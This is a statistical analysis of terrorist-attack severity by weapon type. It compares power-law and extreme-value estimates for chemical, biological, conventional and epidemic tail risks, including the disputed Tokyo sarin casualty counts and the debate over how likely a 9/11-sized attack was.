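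The gap between 1.5 and 2.52 is nearly five times its standard error, but the comparison is between chemical attacks that mostly harmed a few people and bombings that harmed at least 49. The Tokyo attack is the only evidence that the curve for chemical weapons stays flat at high casualty levels. It is informative, though, because if chemical and biological attacks had the same chance as bombings of reaching each level, the chance that one of the 19 would cause 5,012 casualties would be only about 1 in 700.

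### Where chemical attacks would overtake bombings

Bombings are far more common than chemical and biological attacks, but they become rarer much faster as severity rises. Their two curves cross at the severity x where both give the same expected number of attacks:

19 × x^(−0.5) = 412 × (x / 49)^(−1.52).

Collecting the powers of x on one side gives x^1.02 = (412 / 19) × 49^1.52, which is about 8,040, so the crossing point is about 6,700 casualties. Smaller attacks are more likely to be bombings, and larger ones are more likely to be chemical or biological.

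This estimate is very uncertain. Lowering the chemical and biological α by one standard error, to 1.3, puts the crossing at about 1,600 casualties, and raising it to 1.7 puts it at about 58,000. Even if both power laws are correct, the true value has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside that range. The central estimate is also higher than the casualty count of any attack in the data. At 7,000 casualties, each curve gives about one attack every 165 years.

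Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, used a different method to compare conventional weapons with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and found a similar crossing point. The RAND-MIPT database listed only 67 chemical or biological incidents and no radiological ones, so they compiled their own list of 450 incidents between 1950 and 2005. The list includes direct uses of CBRN materials and incidents that threatened their containment, but not hoaxes or accidents. None involved a nuclear weapon.

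They used the highest casualty total on any single day in each half-year and discarded the rest. To the logarithms of these maximums they fitted the generalized extreme value distribution, a curve for the largest of many random values. The chance that the maximum does not exceed z is

G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ) / σ]^(−1/ξ)),

where μ sets the position of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the heaviness of its tail. If the chance of exceeding some level in half a year is p, the chance in a full year is 1 − (1 − p)². For the comparison between weapons, they used only the years from 1977, because earlier CBRN data were sketchy. Their estimates allow for trends over time and describe the risk at the end of the data.

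| Casualties in one day | Yearly chance, CBRN | Yearly chance, conventional | CBRN share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.28 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 5,000 or more | 0.11 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.08 | 0.03 | 73% |

On these estimates, CBRN weapons overtake conventional ones a little below 5,000 casualties. Mohtadi and Murshid call their analysis "at best crude" and give no margins of error for these figures. Their 2009 companion paper, *Risk Analysis of Chemical, Biological, or Radionuclear Threats*, puts the chance of an event with 5,000 casualties between 0.1 and 0.3.

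The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both cover the period that includes the Tokyo attack. That attack is likely to strongly influence any curve for chemical weapons.

### How many people the Tokyo attack harmed

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries. It counts as injured the people who received payments under a law to compensate the cult's victims. Jiji Press' *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (2025) gives 14 deaths and over 6,000 injuries. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, refers to a dozen deaths and more than a thousand injuries.

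Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an injury. *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks* (Vale, 2005) reports that more than 5,000 people sought medical attention, of whom 984 were moderately poisoned and 54 severely, and that 12 people died. The pattern was similar at St. Luke's International Hospital, which saw 641 patients on the day of the attack, according to *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues. Five arrived in critical condition, and two of them died. The hospital admitted another 106 with mild to moderate symptoms, and the remaining 530 had only mild ones.

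Clauset and colleagues call the Tokyo figure of 5,012 "erroneously high" and cite Bogen and Jones (2006), *Risks of Mortality and Morbidity from Worldwide Terrorism*, which analyzes the same database. That paper uses adjusted data with 86,568 casualties, while an earlier report, *Risks from Worldwide Terrorism*, has 91,346 for the same numbers of attacks and deaths. The adjustment therefore removed 4,778 injuries. A large cut to the Tokyo figure would explain most of this, although several smaller corrections could add up to the same total.

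"Erroneously" seems too strong. About 5,000 is a reasonable count of the people who sought help, though far too high for the number seriously poisoned. Counting only serious cases for Tokyo would also be unfair, because the 5,000 injuries in the largest bombing probably include many minor ones.

Using the lower Tokyo figure cuts the largest casualty count by four-fifths but changes α only modestly, because the estimate depends on the logarithms of the counts. For a whole-number power law that starts at one casualty, an α of 1.5 corresponds to an average ln x of about 1.51, where x is the number of casualties in an attack. Replacing the Tokyo figure changes that average, and therefore α and the crossing point with bombings.

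| Tokyo casualties | People included | α | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,012 | All recorded casualties | 1.50 | 7,000 |
| 1,050 | Deaths, severe and moderate poisonings | 1.52 | 8,000 |
| 66 | Deaths and severe poisonings | 1.57 | 13,000 |
| None | Attack left out | 1.63 | 25,000 |

Even leaving out the Tokyo attack entirely changes α by less than its standard error of 0.2, so the small number of attacks is a bigger problem than the dispute about Tokyo. But without Tokyo, the record would contain no chemical or biological attack with even 200 casualties, and estimating a crossing point of 25,000 casualties would mean extrapolating over more than two orders of magnitude.

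The fits also leave out attacks that harmed nobody. Mohtadi and Murshid counted 67 chemical or biological incidents in the RAND-MIPT database, but only 19 appear in the power-law fit, which suggests that about 70% caused no casualties. For all weapons together, the share is about 62%. Leaving these attacks out affects the risk per attempt but does not bias α, which describes only attacks that cause casualties. According to the fitted curve, about 3% of chemical and biological attacks with casualties would reach 1,000 casualties, or about 0.9% when the attacks that harmed nobody are included.

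### Counting deaths instead of casualties

Chemical weapons look much less exceptional when severity is measured in deaths. Tucker thinks a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people than the Tokyo attack did. Mohtadi and Murshid compare weapons by casualties because the CBRN incidents in their list caused too few deaths to fit a curve to.

The ratio of deaths to injuries varies greatly between weapons. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* (Alruqi, 2026) calculated it from attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2020. For every 100 people wounded, edged weapons killed 245, firearms 176 and explosives 38. The Tokyo sarin attack killed about 0.2 for every 100 wounded.

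For each weapon type, Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 or more people, the New York toll on 9/11. They removed the New York attack from the data, then fitted a separate power law to the deaths for each weapon in many random resamples.

| Weapon | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37.4% | 16.7% to 76.6% |
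| Fire | 13.7% | 1.2% to 33.9% |
| Firearms | 11.8% | 1.5% to 32% |
| Other or unknown | 5.5% | 0% to 23.6% |
| Chemical or biological | 2.3% | 0% to 8.5% |
| Knives | 0.9% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Any weapon | 56.4% | 33.8% to 83.9% |

Chemical and biological weapons come second to last. Clauset and Woodard explain that such attacks have been rare at every size, which outweighs their heavy tail. When each chance p of at least one attack is converted to an expected number of attacks, about −ln(1 − p), these weapons account for only about 3% of the expected attacks with 2,749 or more deaths. In the 2007 fits, they account for about 22% of the expected attacks with 2,749 or more casualties. Counting casualties instead of deaths therefore raises their share about sevenfold, a bigger change than most of the disputes about Tokyo could make.

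The 2007 data include only 133 attacks with fire, but in this table the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized death toll from fire is about six times that from chemical and biological weapons, and slightly higher than that from firearms. Fire also has the second-heaviest casualty tail. A policy that reserved its strictest precautions for CBRN weapons would leave out fire. However, the interval for fire's estimated chance is very wide, with a lower end close to 1%.

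The figure for other weapons shows a limit of sorting by weapon. This group includes the deadliest attack in the record, but the group's other attacks imply only about a 1 in 18 chance of one that large. The attackers used airliners as weapons, and the earlier attacks in this mixed category of unknown and unconventional weapons were a poor guide to how deadly that could be.

Fitting a separate power law to each weapon type also gives a higher total risk, with a 56% chance compared with about 35% over the same period when one power law covers all weapons. The choice of categories can therefore affect the estimated risk even when the attacks are the same. However, the two intervals overlap heavily, so the difference doesn't show that separate curves are better.

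### More recent counts

Larger databases now cover many more chemical attacks. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 353 in the GTD. The yearly number peaked at 32 in 2016 and had fallen to between three and five by 2020–2021. The largest number of people injured in a single attack varied enormously with the chemical:

| Chemical | Most people injured in one attack |
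|---|---|
| Nerve agents and organophosphates | 5,500 |
| Tear gas | 1,500 |
| Poisons such as arsenic and strychnine | 301 |
| Chlorine | 250 |
| Cyanide | 53 |
| Acid | 46 |
| Mercury | 5 |

If each weapon type has its own tail, "chemical" is probably too broad a category. An acid attack has more in common with a stabbing than with a sarin release on a train, and a curve fitted to both describes neither very well.

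The same paper is a poor source for total casualties. It gives 44 deaths and 996 injuries for all 353 attacks, but its own table includes one attack with 200 deaths and another with 5,500 injuries. It also gives only seven deaths and 500 injuries for the Tokyo attack. Vale reports that an earlier Aum Shinrikyo attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994, killed seven people and exposed about 600 to sarin, so someone probably confused the two attacks.

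The GTD itself has a much higher figure for Tokyo. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* (Shin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,500 injuries from it, which matches the maximum for nerve agents in the table above. That attack caused 61% of all the injuries from 779 terrorist attacks in the region. The three attacks with the most casualties all involved chemical weapons, although attackers used explosives about 18 times as often.

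*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) implies a third injury figure for Tokyo. It uses a separate database, also from START, of 565 events involving non-state actors between 1990 and 2020. Among the ten countries with the most events, Iraq had the highest average, at 46.74 injuries per event. Japan had 40 events and a lower average, so its total, including Tokyo, must be below about 1,870. A count of only the moderate and severe poisonings in Tokyo, about 1,040, would fit. The three studies therefore put Tokyo's injuries at 500, 5,500 and something under 1,870, probably because the first contains a mix-up and the third defines injury more strictly.

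The difference is large enough to change the average for chemical weapons. Tin and colleagues report 17 injuries per chemical event. Counting 5,500 injuries in Tokyo would raise it to at least 26.

Their data also separate chemical from biological weapons, which the 2007 fits combine:

| Agent | Events | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per event | Injuries per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 | 2.22 | 17.37 |
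| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The database includes plots and threats as well as completed attacks, which lowers these averages and is why it can list 18 nuclear events without a nuclear explosion. The heavy tail of "chemical or biological" attacks comes almost entirely from chemicals. The 123 biological events show no sign of a heavy tail, but they include no large outbreak, so they are weak evidence about agents that spread between people.

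These totals also cast doubt on Mohtadi and Murshid's estimates. A constant yearly chance of 0.28 would mean about four years between 2006 and 2020 with a CBRN day of at least 1,000 casualties. Those four days would account for at least 4,000, or nearly half, of the 8,629 deaths and injuries that Tin and colleagues count for the whole period from 1990. The estimate was too high unless casualties were that concentrated.

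### When the attackers matter more than the weapon

Knives have the thinnest tail in the 2007 fits, with an α of 2.6 and no attack above 107 casualties. Alruqi's newer data, from the GTD, include 2,616 attacks with edged weapons. The median attack had one victim, and 61% had one or two, but the largest, a massacre at Mai Kadra in Ethiopia in 2020, killed 766 people.

The 2007 curve for knives fails badly on this larger record:

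| Victims | Attacks found by Alruqi | Attacks expected from the 2007 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 852 | 852 (starting point) |
| 10 or more | 272 | 124 |
| 25 or more | 99 | 29 |
| 100 or more | 15 | 3 |

Matching the number of attacks with 100 or more victims would require an α of about 2.2, a heavier tail than the 2007 fits give for firearms. Knives have not changed in a way that could explain this. Nine of the 20 largest attacks took place in sub-Saharan Africa and six in Algeria, many of them during civil wars or mass killings in the 1990s. Large armed groups carried out several of these massacres, which the GTD includes because it defines terrorism broadly.

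A weapon's exponent, unlike its weight or range, therefore depends on who uses the weapon, how many users there are and which attacks the compilers count as terrorism. The same could be true of chemical weapons, but the RAND-MIPT data contain too few chemical attacks to tell.

The number of attackers probably limits the harm from some weapons more than from others. A person with a machete can harm only so many people, so a massacre of hundreds normally takes many attackers. Releasing sarin takes far fewer. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, five cult leaders released the gas in Tokyo by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. Weapon type probably matters most in cases like this, where a few people can harm as many as a large armed group could.

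## How many people each kind of attack could harm

A fitted power law has no upper limit. It gives an attack that has killed 800 million people the same chance of reaching 8 billion deaths as it gives one that has killed 8 billion of reaching 80 billion, although only about 8 billion people are alive. Real attacks have a cap, which is the largest severity that a given kind of attack could physically reach. The cap hardly affects a weapon's average harm if the tail of its casualty distribution is thin, but if the tail is heavy, the cap can affect the average more than anything in the data.

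### What a cap does to a power law

The simplest way to add a cap H is to cut the curve off there and rescale it so that the probabilities still add up to one. With α = 1.5 and x_min = 1, the values for chemical and biological attacks in the 2007 fits, the exceedance probability becomes

P(X ≥ x) = (x^(−0.5) − H^(−0.5)) / (1 − H^(−0.5)).

The mean is (√H − 1) / (1 − 1/√H), which simplifies to √H. Raising the cap a hundredfold therefore raises the mean tenfold.

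| Cap (casualties) | Median | Mean | Attacks with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 2.2% |
| 1 million | 4 | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 8 billion | 4 | 89,000 | 3.2% |

The typical attack harms the same number of people in every row, but the mean grows almost 900-fold from the smallest cap to the largest. With a cap of 1 million, the 0.9% of attacks that harm at least 10,000 people cause 90% of all casualties. If α were 2.5, the mean would be about 3 for all three caps.

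Past attacks provide little evidence of where the cap is. Even with no cap, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 19 chemical and biological attacks in those fits would exceed the 5,012 casualties recorded for Tokyo.

Mohtadi and Murshid had the same difficulty with deaths from all kinds of terrorism. Their extreme-value curve had no upper limit when they fitted it to the death tolls (ξ was positive), but it ended at exp(μ − σ/ξ) when they fitted it to the logarithms of the tolls (ξ was negative). In their simplest model, with no trend over time, that limit is about 12,000 deaths in a day, but moving ξ by one standard error changes it to about 3,200 or 120,000. They consider a limit reasonable because most terrorists use conventional weapons, which is a judgement about weapons that the statistics alone don't support.

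### What limits the harm

Guns, vehicles, bombs and fires harm people near the site of the attack. A toxic release harms people as far as the substance spreads before it becomes too dilute to cause harm. The harm from a nuclear weapon depends on its yield and on how many people live nearby. People infected by a contagious agent can infect others, so the number exposed at the start doesn't limit the total.

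The table gives a severe case of each kind of attack. Where there is no good example from terrorism, it lists an accident, an act of war or a natural epidemic instead.

| Means | Main limit | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | People in range before the shooting stops | Las Vegas, 2017: 60 deaths |
| Vehicles | People in the vehicle's path | Nice, 2016: 86 deaths |
| Explosives | People near the blast | Nairobi, 1998: 213 deaths, about 5,000 injuries |
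| Toxic release | Area of harmful concentration | Bhopal, 1984 (accident): thousands of deaths |
| Nuclear weapon | Yield and population density | Hiroshima, 1945: roughly 70,000 to 140,000 deaths |
| Contagious agent | Number of susceptible people, and the response | Black Death: about 138 million deaths |

Two hazards can have the same exponent but very different caps on deaths. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports an exponent (α) of 1.51 for deaths in both earthquakes and wildfires. But the 912 earthquakes in its data killed about 2,800 people each on average, and the 146 wildfires killed about 25. The exponent alone would be a poor basis for predicting a wildfire with a million deaths. The wildfire exponent is also less certain than its stated error of 0.01 suggests, because an error that small would require about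 2,600 fires in the tail, far more than the 146 in the data.

### Forecasts of the deadliest mass shootings

Firearms are a good test case for weapons limited by reach, because criminologists have forecast the deadliest shootings directly. The record death toll for a mass public shooting in the United States has been broken repeatedly, rising from 21 in 1984 to 23 in 1991, 32 in 2007, 49 in 2016 and 60 in 2017. Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why have public mass shootings become more deadly?*, note that the number of people shot in such attacks reached a 40-year high in 2016.

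Grant Duwe, a criminologist at the Minnesota Department of Corrections, described the forecast in the National Institute of Justice's *Advancing Understanding, and Informing Prevention of Public Mass Shootings*. He and his colleagues used 156 shootings between 1976 and 2018 that killed 1,092 people. Each had at least four deaths from gunfire in a public place and no connection with another crime, such as robbery. They fitted three curves to the tail: a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential. They then combined each curve with low, average and high assumptions about how often shootings would occur, a method they took from Clauset and Woodard's work on terrorism. Duwe gave these chances of at least one such shooting within ten years:

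| Deaths | Few shootings | Many shootings |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or more | 38% | 51% |
| 60 or more | 26% | 37% |
| 75 or more | 16% | 24% |
| 100 or more | 9% | 13% |

The published version, *Forecasting the Severity of Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (2021), puts the chance of another attack as deadly as Las Vegas before 2040 at 35%, with a 90% interval from 8% to 72%. This is lower than the 45% over twenty years implied by even Duwe's lowest ten-year figure, 26%. The project's final report, *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021), gives 30% with the same interval. It doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with the width of the interval.

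The probabilities in the table fall about as fast as a power law with an α of 3.3. If they keep falling at that rate, the chance that a mass shooting in the United States kills 1,000 people is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,400 per decade. The true chance is probably lower, because this calculation puts no cap on the number of deaths.

Equipment and the number of attackers also affect the limit. Fox reports that state bans on large-capacity magazines were associated with 38% fewer deaths per mass public shooting (95% interval 12% to 57%). The American forecast mostly leaves out the number of attackers because nearly all of these shootings had a single gunman. For each kind of attack worldwide, Mohtadi and Murshid estimated the one-day death toll that had a 1% chance of being reached in any given year. It was about 600 for armed attacks, though this depends heavily on the 2004 school siege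 in Beslan, Russia. It was between 2,200 and 2,800 for bombings, and about 100 or less for kidnappings and assassinations.

### How epidemics grow

An epidemic can begin with one case and reach most of the world. In the simplest model, each infected person infects R others on average. If the number varies at random according to a Poisson distribution, the chance that one case leads to n cases in total is, for large n, roughly proportional to

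n^(−1.5) × (R e^(1−R))^n.

When R is 1, the second factor is also 1, which leaves a power law with an α of 1.5. When R is 0.9, the second factor falls by about 0.5% with each additional case, so outbreaks rarely exceed several hundred cases. When R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or keeps growing until people change their behaviour or too few susceptible people remain.

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) uses a model of this kind to explain why epidemic deaths might follow a power law. People respond to a large epidemic with measures that reduce R, and if these measures keep R close to 1, the total would follow the power law above. Corral calls this picture highly idealized.

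The main historical evidence is a list of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that the median death toll among these epidemics was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The tail is so heavy that the mean of the underlying distribution appears to be infinite, although it must be finite because a disease can't kill more people than are alive.

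To solve this, they applied a method they had developed for wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They set the cap H at the world population, 7.7 billion, and converted each death toll y into

z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll. For small epidemics z is almost equal to y, but as y approaches H, z goes to infinity. They could therefore fit an unbounded curve to z and convert the result back into a distribution that ends at H. Above 200,000 deaths they estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, which corresponds to an α of about 1.6.

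The capped curve has a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they put it at 20.1 million, compared with a mean of 13.9 million in the record. Their estimate seems too low for their own fit. Their formula gives about 20 million only with a scale parameter that describes all 72 epidemics. With the scale they fitted above 200,000 deaths, it gives about 57 million. Both estimates depend on a part of the curve far beyond any recorded epidemic.

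Corral reanalyzed the same list and doubts that it shows a power law. His best power law starts at about 33,000 deaths and has a cumulative exponent of 0.34, or an α of 1.34, but a log-normal fits all 72 epidemics at least as well. His estimate of α also rises as the tail starts higher, reaching 1.45 at 360,000 deaths and passing 2 at the highest starting points. A log-normal would produce this drift, but a true power law with so small an exponent generally would not. Corral also simulated log-normal epidemics and could not tell them apart from the real ones.

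A log-normal distribution is only slightly more reassuring than a power law. Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. It is 21 million based on the historical record, 109 million under the log-normal and infinite under the power law. The two curves differ more for the most extreme epidemics. About 1.7% of epidemics that kill 33,000 people would go on to kill 5 billion under the power law, compared with about 0.1% under the log-normal.

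The list is incomplete. It has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and Corral names ten years in which Spain had a large epidemic that is missing from the list. Medicine and travel have also changed a great deal since most of these epidemics. The record is good evidence that contagion can kill tens of millions of people, but it only weakly supports any particular exponent.

### Extending the power law to biological attacks

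Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extended the terrorism curve to human extinction in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calling this a "naive power law extrapolation". They used the α of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster would end in extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year.

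The calculation also uses an exponent for casualties to estimate deaths, and that exponent comes mostly from chemical attacks, which cannot spread from person to person. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but by the paper's own figures, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. That was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. If all 42 had followed the curve, about 13 would have killed ten or more people. Counting only fatal attacks would reduce the estimate to about 3 in 100 million per year.

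The estimate also doesn't account for the cap on deaths. Cutting the curve off at 8 billion deaths would lower the chance of exceeding 5 billion by about four-fifths, but the gradual limit that Cirillo and Taleb use would lower it by only a fifth. Corral's warning against choosing the shape of the curve's final decline arbitrarily therefore applies here too.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give estimates from two other methods. A model based on accidents and misuse in pathogen research put the risk of extinction at between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million per year. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference, the median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or about 2 in 10,000 per year. The highest of these figures is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe all of them as rough guesses, and point out that historical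 data leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons easier to build.

Extrapolations for war have the same weakness. According to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, political scientist Bear Braumoeller's power law implies a 3 in 10,000 chance that a given war kills 8 billion people. But *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports that the frequency of annual conflict deaths drops abruptly above about 0.1% of the world population. Power laws fitted only to years above that level make extinction astronomically unlikely.

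### Which weapons can reach the extreme tail

Physical limits suggest that only a few weapon types could kill 100,000 people or more in one attack. A gun, a vehicle or an ordinary bomb would have to reach more people than almost any single place holds. Nuclear weapons and contagious agents can kill that many, and a toxic release might under exceptional conditions. Even these would threaten humanity as a whole only in unusual circumstances. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* concludes that terrorists could cause existential harm only under a rare combination of political, technological and other conditions. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that anything severe enough to cause extinction has been either very improbable historically or unprecedented, so estimates are deeply uncertain.

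The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best reason to distrust such limits. Mohtadi and Murshid report that the next deadliest day of terrorism in that half-year had 259 deaths, 252 of them from a single attack in Angola. They add that nobody could have predicted an attack on the scale of 9/11 from the earlier history of terrorism in the United States. Airliners and skyscrapers had existed for decades, but an analyst in 2000 might still have taken the number of people on board as the limit for a hijacking, which would have been too low by a factor of ten or more. Thousands more people were in the towers than died there, so even this attack killed fewer people than it could have.

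Ordinary things can also kill many people by accident. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found an α of 1.81 for miscellaneous accidents with more than 100 deaths, which implies that about 15% of them kill more than 1,000 people, compared with about 4% for terrorism.

The 9/11 attacks exceeded the apparent limit of conventional attacks, but they killed thousands of people, not hundreds of thousands. They are strong evidence that a list of dangerous weapons can miss an attack that kills 1,000 people, but much weaker evidence that it would miss one that kills a million. Weapon type is therefore a poor guide to which attacks could kill a few thousand people, but a fairly good guide to which could kill more than 100,000.

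## The case that the record cannot settle the extreme tail

Physical limits help show which attacks could kill 100,000 people, but not how likely such attacks are. To estimate their likelihood, researchers have to extend a curve beyond the deadliest attacks on record, where the choice of curve matters most.

Clauset and Woodard's 2013 study is a good test case because it requires only a short extrapolation. They estimated the chance that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 or more people, the New York toll on 9/11. The next deadliest attack in their data killed about 500.

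The journal that published Clauset and Woodard's *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* also published six comments on it (Mohler, 2013; Reich and Porter, 2013; White, 2013; Gill, 2013; Schoenberg, 2013; Cui, Rohe and Zhang, 2013). As Paddock (2013) noted in an accompanying editorial, the commenters questioned the quality of the data, the modelling of rare events and the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in a rejoinder.

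### How the estimate works

Clauset and Woodard first removed the New York attack, so that it couldn't influence the estimate of its own likelihood. From the remaining deadly attacks they drew a new record of the same length at random. They drew with replacement, so some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They then fitted a tail to this resampled record and counted the attacks in the tail, n. If F is the fitted chance that an attack in the tail kills fewer than 2,749 people, the chance that at least one kills that many is

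1 − F^(n+1).

The extra 1 in the exponent accounts for the attack they had removed. They repeated these steps 10,000 times, took the average as their estimate, and used the spread of the results to calculate a 90% interval.

A calculation by hand, without any resampling, comes close to their answer. The record has 994 attacks with 10 or more deaths, and α is about 2.4. The chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people is

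(2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385.

Multiplying by 994 gives an expected 0.38 such attacks, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

Small changes to the inputs change the chance a lot. Within the stated error of 0.1 in α, it ranges from 49% with an α of 2.3 to 20% with an α of 2.5. If the power law starts at one death instead of 10, the chance is 18%, but that version is clearly wrong about the middle of the record. It implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people, when 7.5% did.

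Clauset and Woodard also tested their algorithm on artificial attacks drawn from a power law, sometimes with one outlier added, and it estimated the true probabilities well. This suggests the method works if the tail is a power law, but it isn't evidence that the sizes of real attacks follow one.

### Curves that fit equally well

To see how much the choice of curve matters, Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with the log-normal and the stretched exponential.

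| Tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail start estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, from 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential, from 10 deaths | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal, from 10 deaths | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The two power-law estimates differ because the algorithm doesn't always start the tail at the same number of deaths. In about half of the resampled records, it started at 9 or 10. In 15%, it started at 4 or 5, which gave a heavier tail with an average α of 2.21.

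Clauset and Woodard would call 9/11 an outlier if its chance were below about 1%. All four estimates are far above that, so the two conclude that 9/11 was not an outlier. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, so this conclusion is more secure than any single figure in the table.

Their statistical tests could not narrow the range. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law (p = 0.40). They then compared the curves in pairs with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed death tolls are under one fitted curve than under another, in units of the difference that chance alone would typically produce. A difference of about two units would normally count as evidence, but the log-normal fit better than the power law by only 0.28 units, and the power law fit better than the stretched exponential by only 0.77.

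The fits left out the New York attack, so it provides a little more evidence. It slightly favours the power law, under which an attack at least that deadly is about 2.7 times as likely as under the log-normal.

Waiting for more 9/11-sized attacks to show whether the power law or the log-normal is correct would take far too long. If the power law is correct and attacks continue at their 1968–2007 rate, the number of such attacks would take about 800 years on average to favour it over the log-normal by 20 to 1. Attacks with several hundred deaths would provide evidence sooner, but the two curves differ less at that size.

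### Where the tail begins

Reich and Porter fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the same data, again without 9/11. Unlike a power law, this curve has a second parameter, which lets it bend. They tried three thresholds:

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ (90% interval) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 9% (3% to 18%) |
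| 50 | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 1% (0% to 7%) |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | about 0% (0% to 0.2%) |

A plot of the average amount by which attacks exceed each possible threshold helps in choosing between thresholds. The plot should be a straight line above a suitable threshold, and by this standard 10 deaths is too low and 100 is high enough. At 100 deaths the estimated ξ is slightly negative, so the curve ends at a largest possible attack of roughly 3,300 deaths.

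Reich and Porter discard so many attacks because different processes may produce moderate and extreme events. In the southern United States, ordinary thunderstorms cause most rain but tropical storms cause most of the extreme rain, so data on thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms. They doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11.

The doubt is reasonable, but the estimate of nearly zero is not much use for planning. It depends on 33 attacks, which are consistent with anything from a hard limit at a few hundred deaths to a moderately heavy tail. It also assigns almost no probability to an attack like 9/11, which did happen. If a separate process produced 9/11, the other 33 attacks contain no information about how soon that process will produce another attack.

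Mohler found the same sensitivity in bombings. A single power law did not fit the deadliest 40 to 50 bombings well. When he let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing fell from 37% to about 4%. The improvement in fit was not conclusive (p = 0.07), and he warns that the 43 bombings above that point may be too small a sample.

Mohler traces the problem to the smallest-gap method that Clauset and Woodard use to choose where the tail starts. The gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions can never be large among the most extreme attacks. The deadliest 40 of 994 attacks, for example, are 4% of all attacks. A curve that put only 2% of attacks in that range would understate their share by half, yet the gap would be just two percentage points. The method can therefore choose a curve that fits attacks with dozens of deaths well but fits attacks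 with hundreds badly.

Schoenberg suggests another alternative from the study of earthquakes, the tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law at first and then falls exponentially. The table below shows how hard a taper would be to detect in the terrorism record. Both curves start at 10 deaths with an α of 2.4, but the tapered one multiplies the exceedance probability by e^(−(x − 10)/1,000).

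| Deaths | Recorded attacks | Expected, power law | Expected, tapered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 103 | 96 | 92 |
| More than 100 | 34 | 37 | 33 |
| About 500 or more | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2,749 or more | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The curves with and without the taper both match the record well up to about 500 deaths. The taper lowers the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack from about 30% to about 2%, and the New York attack is the only clear evidence against the taper.

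In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard argue that flexible curves are likely to overfit, especially as a higher threshold shrinks the sample. They add that statisticians have no settled way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes. Reich and Porter agree that power-law estimates change much less with the threshold. That stability is useful, but it comes partly from the power law having only one parameter, so the estimates would be stable even if the real tail departed from a power law.

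Even the power law's estimates for some subsets of the data depend heavily on where the tail is taken to start. For attacks in OECD countries, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 3% chance of a 9/11-sized attack when an algorithm chose the starting point, and a 23% chance when they fixed it at 10 deaths.

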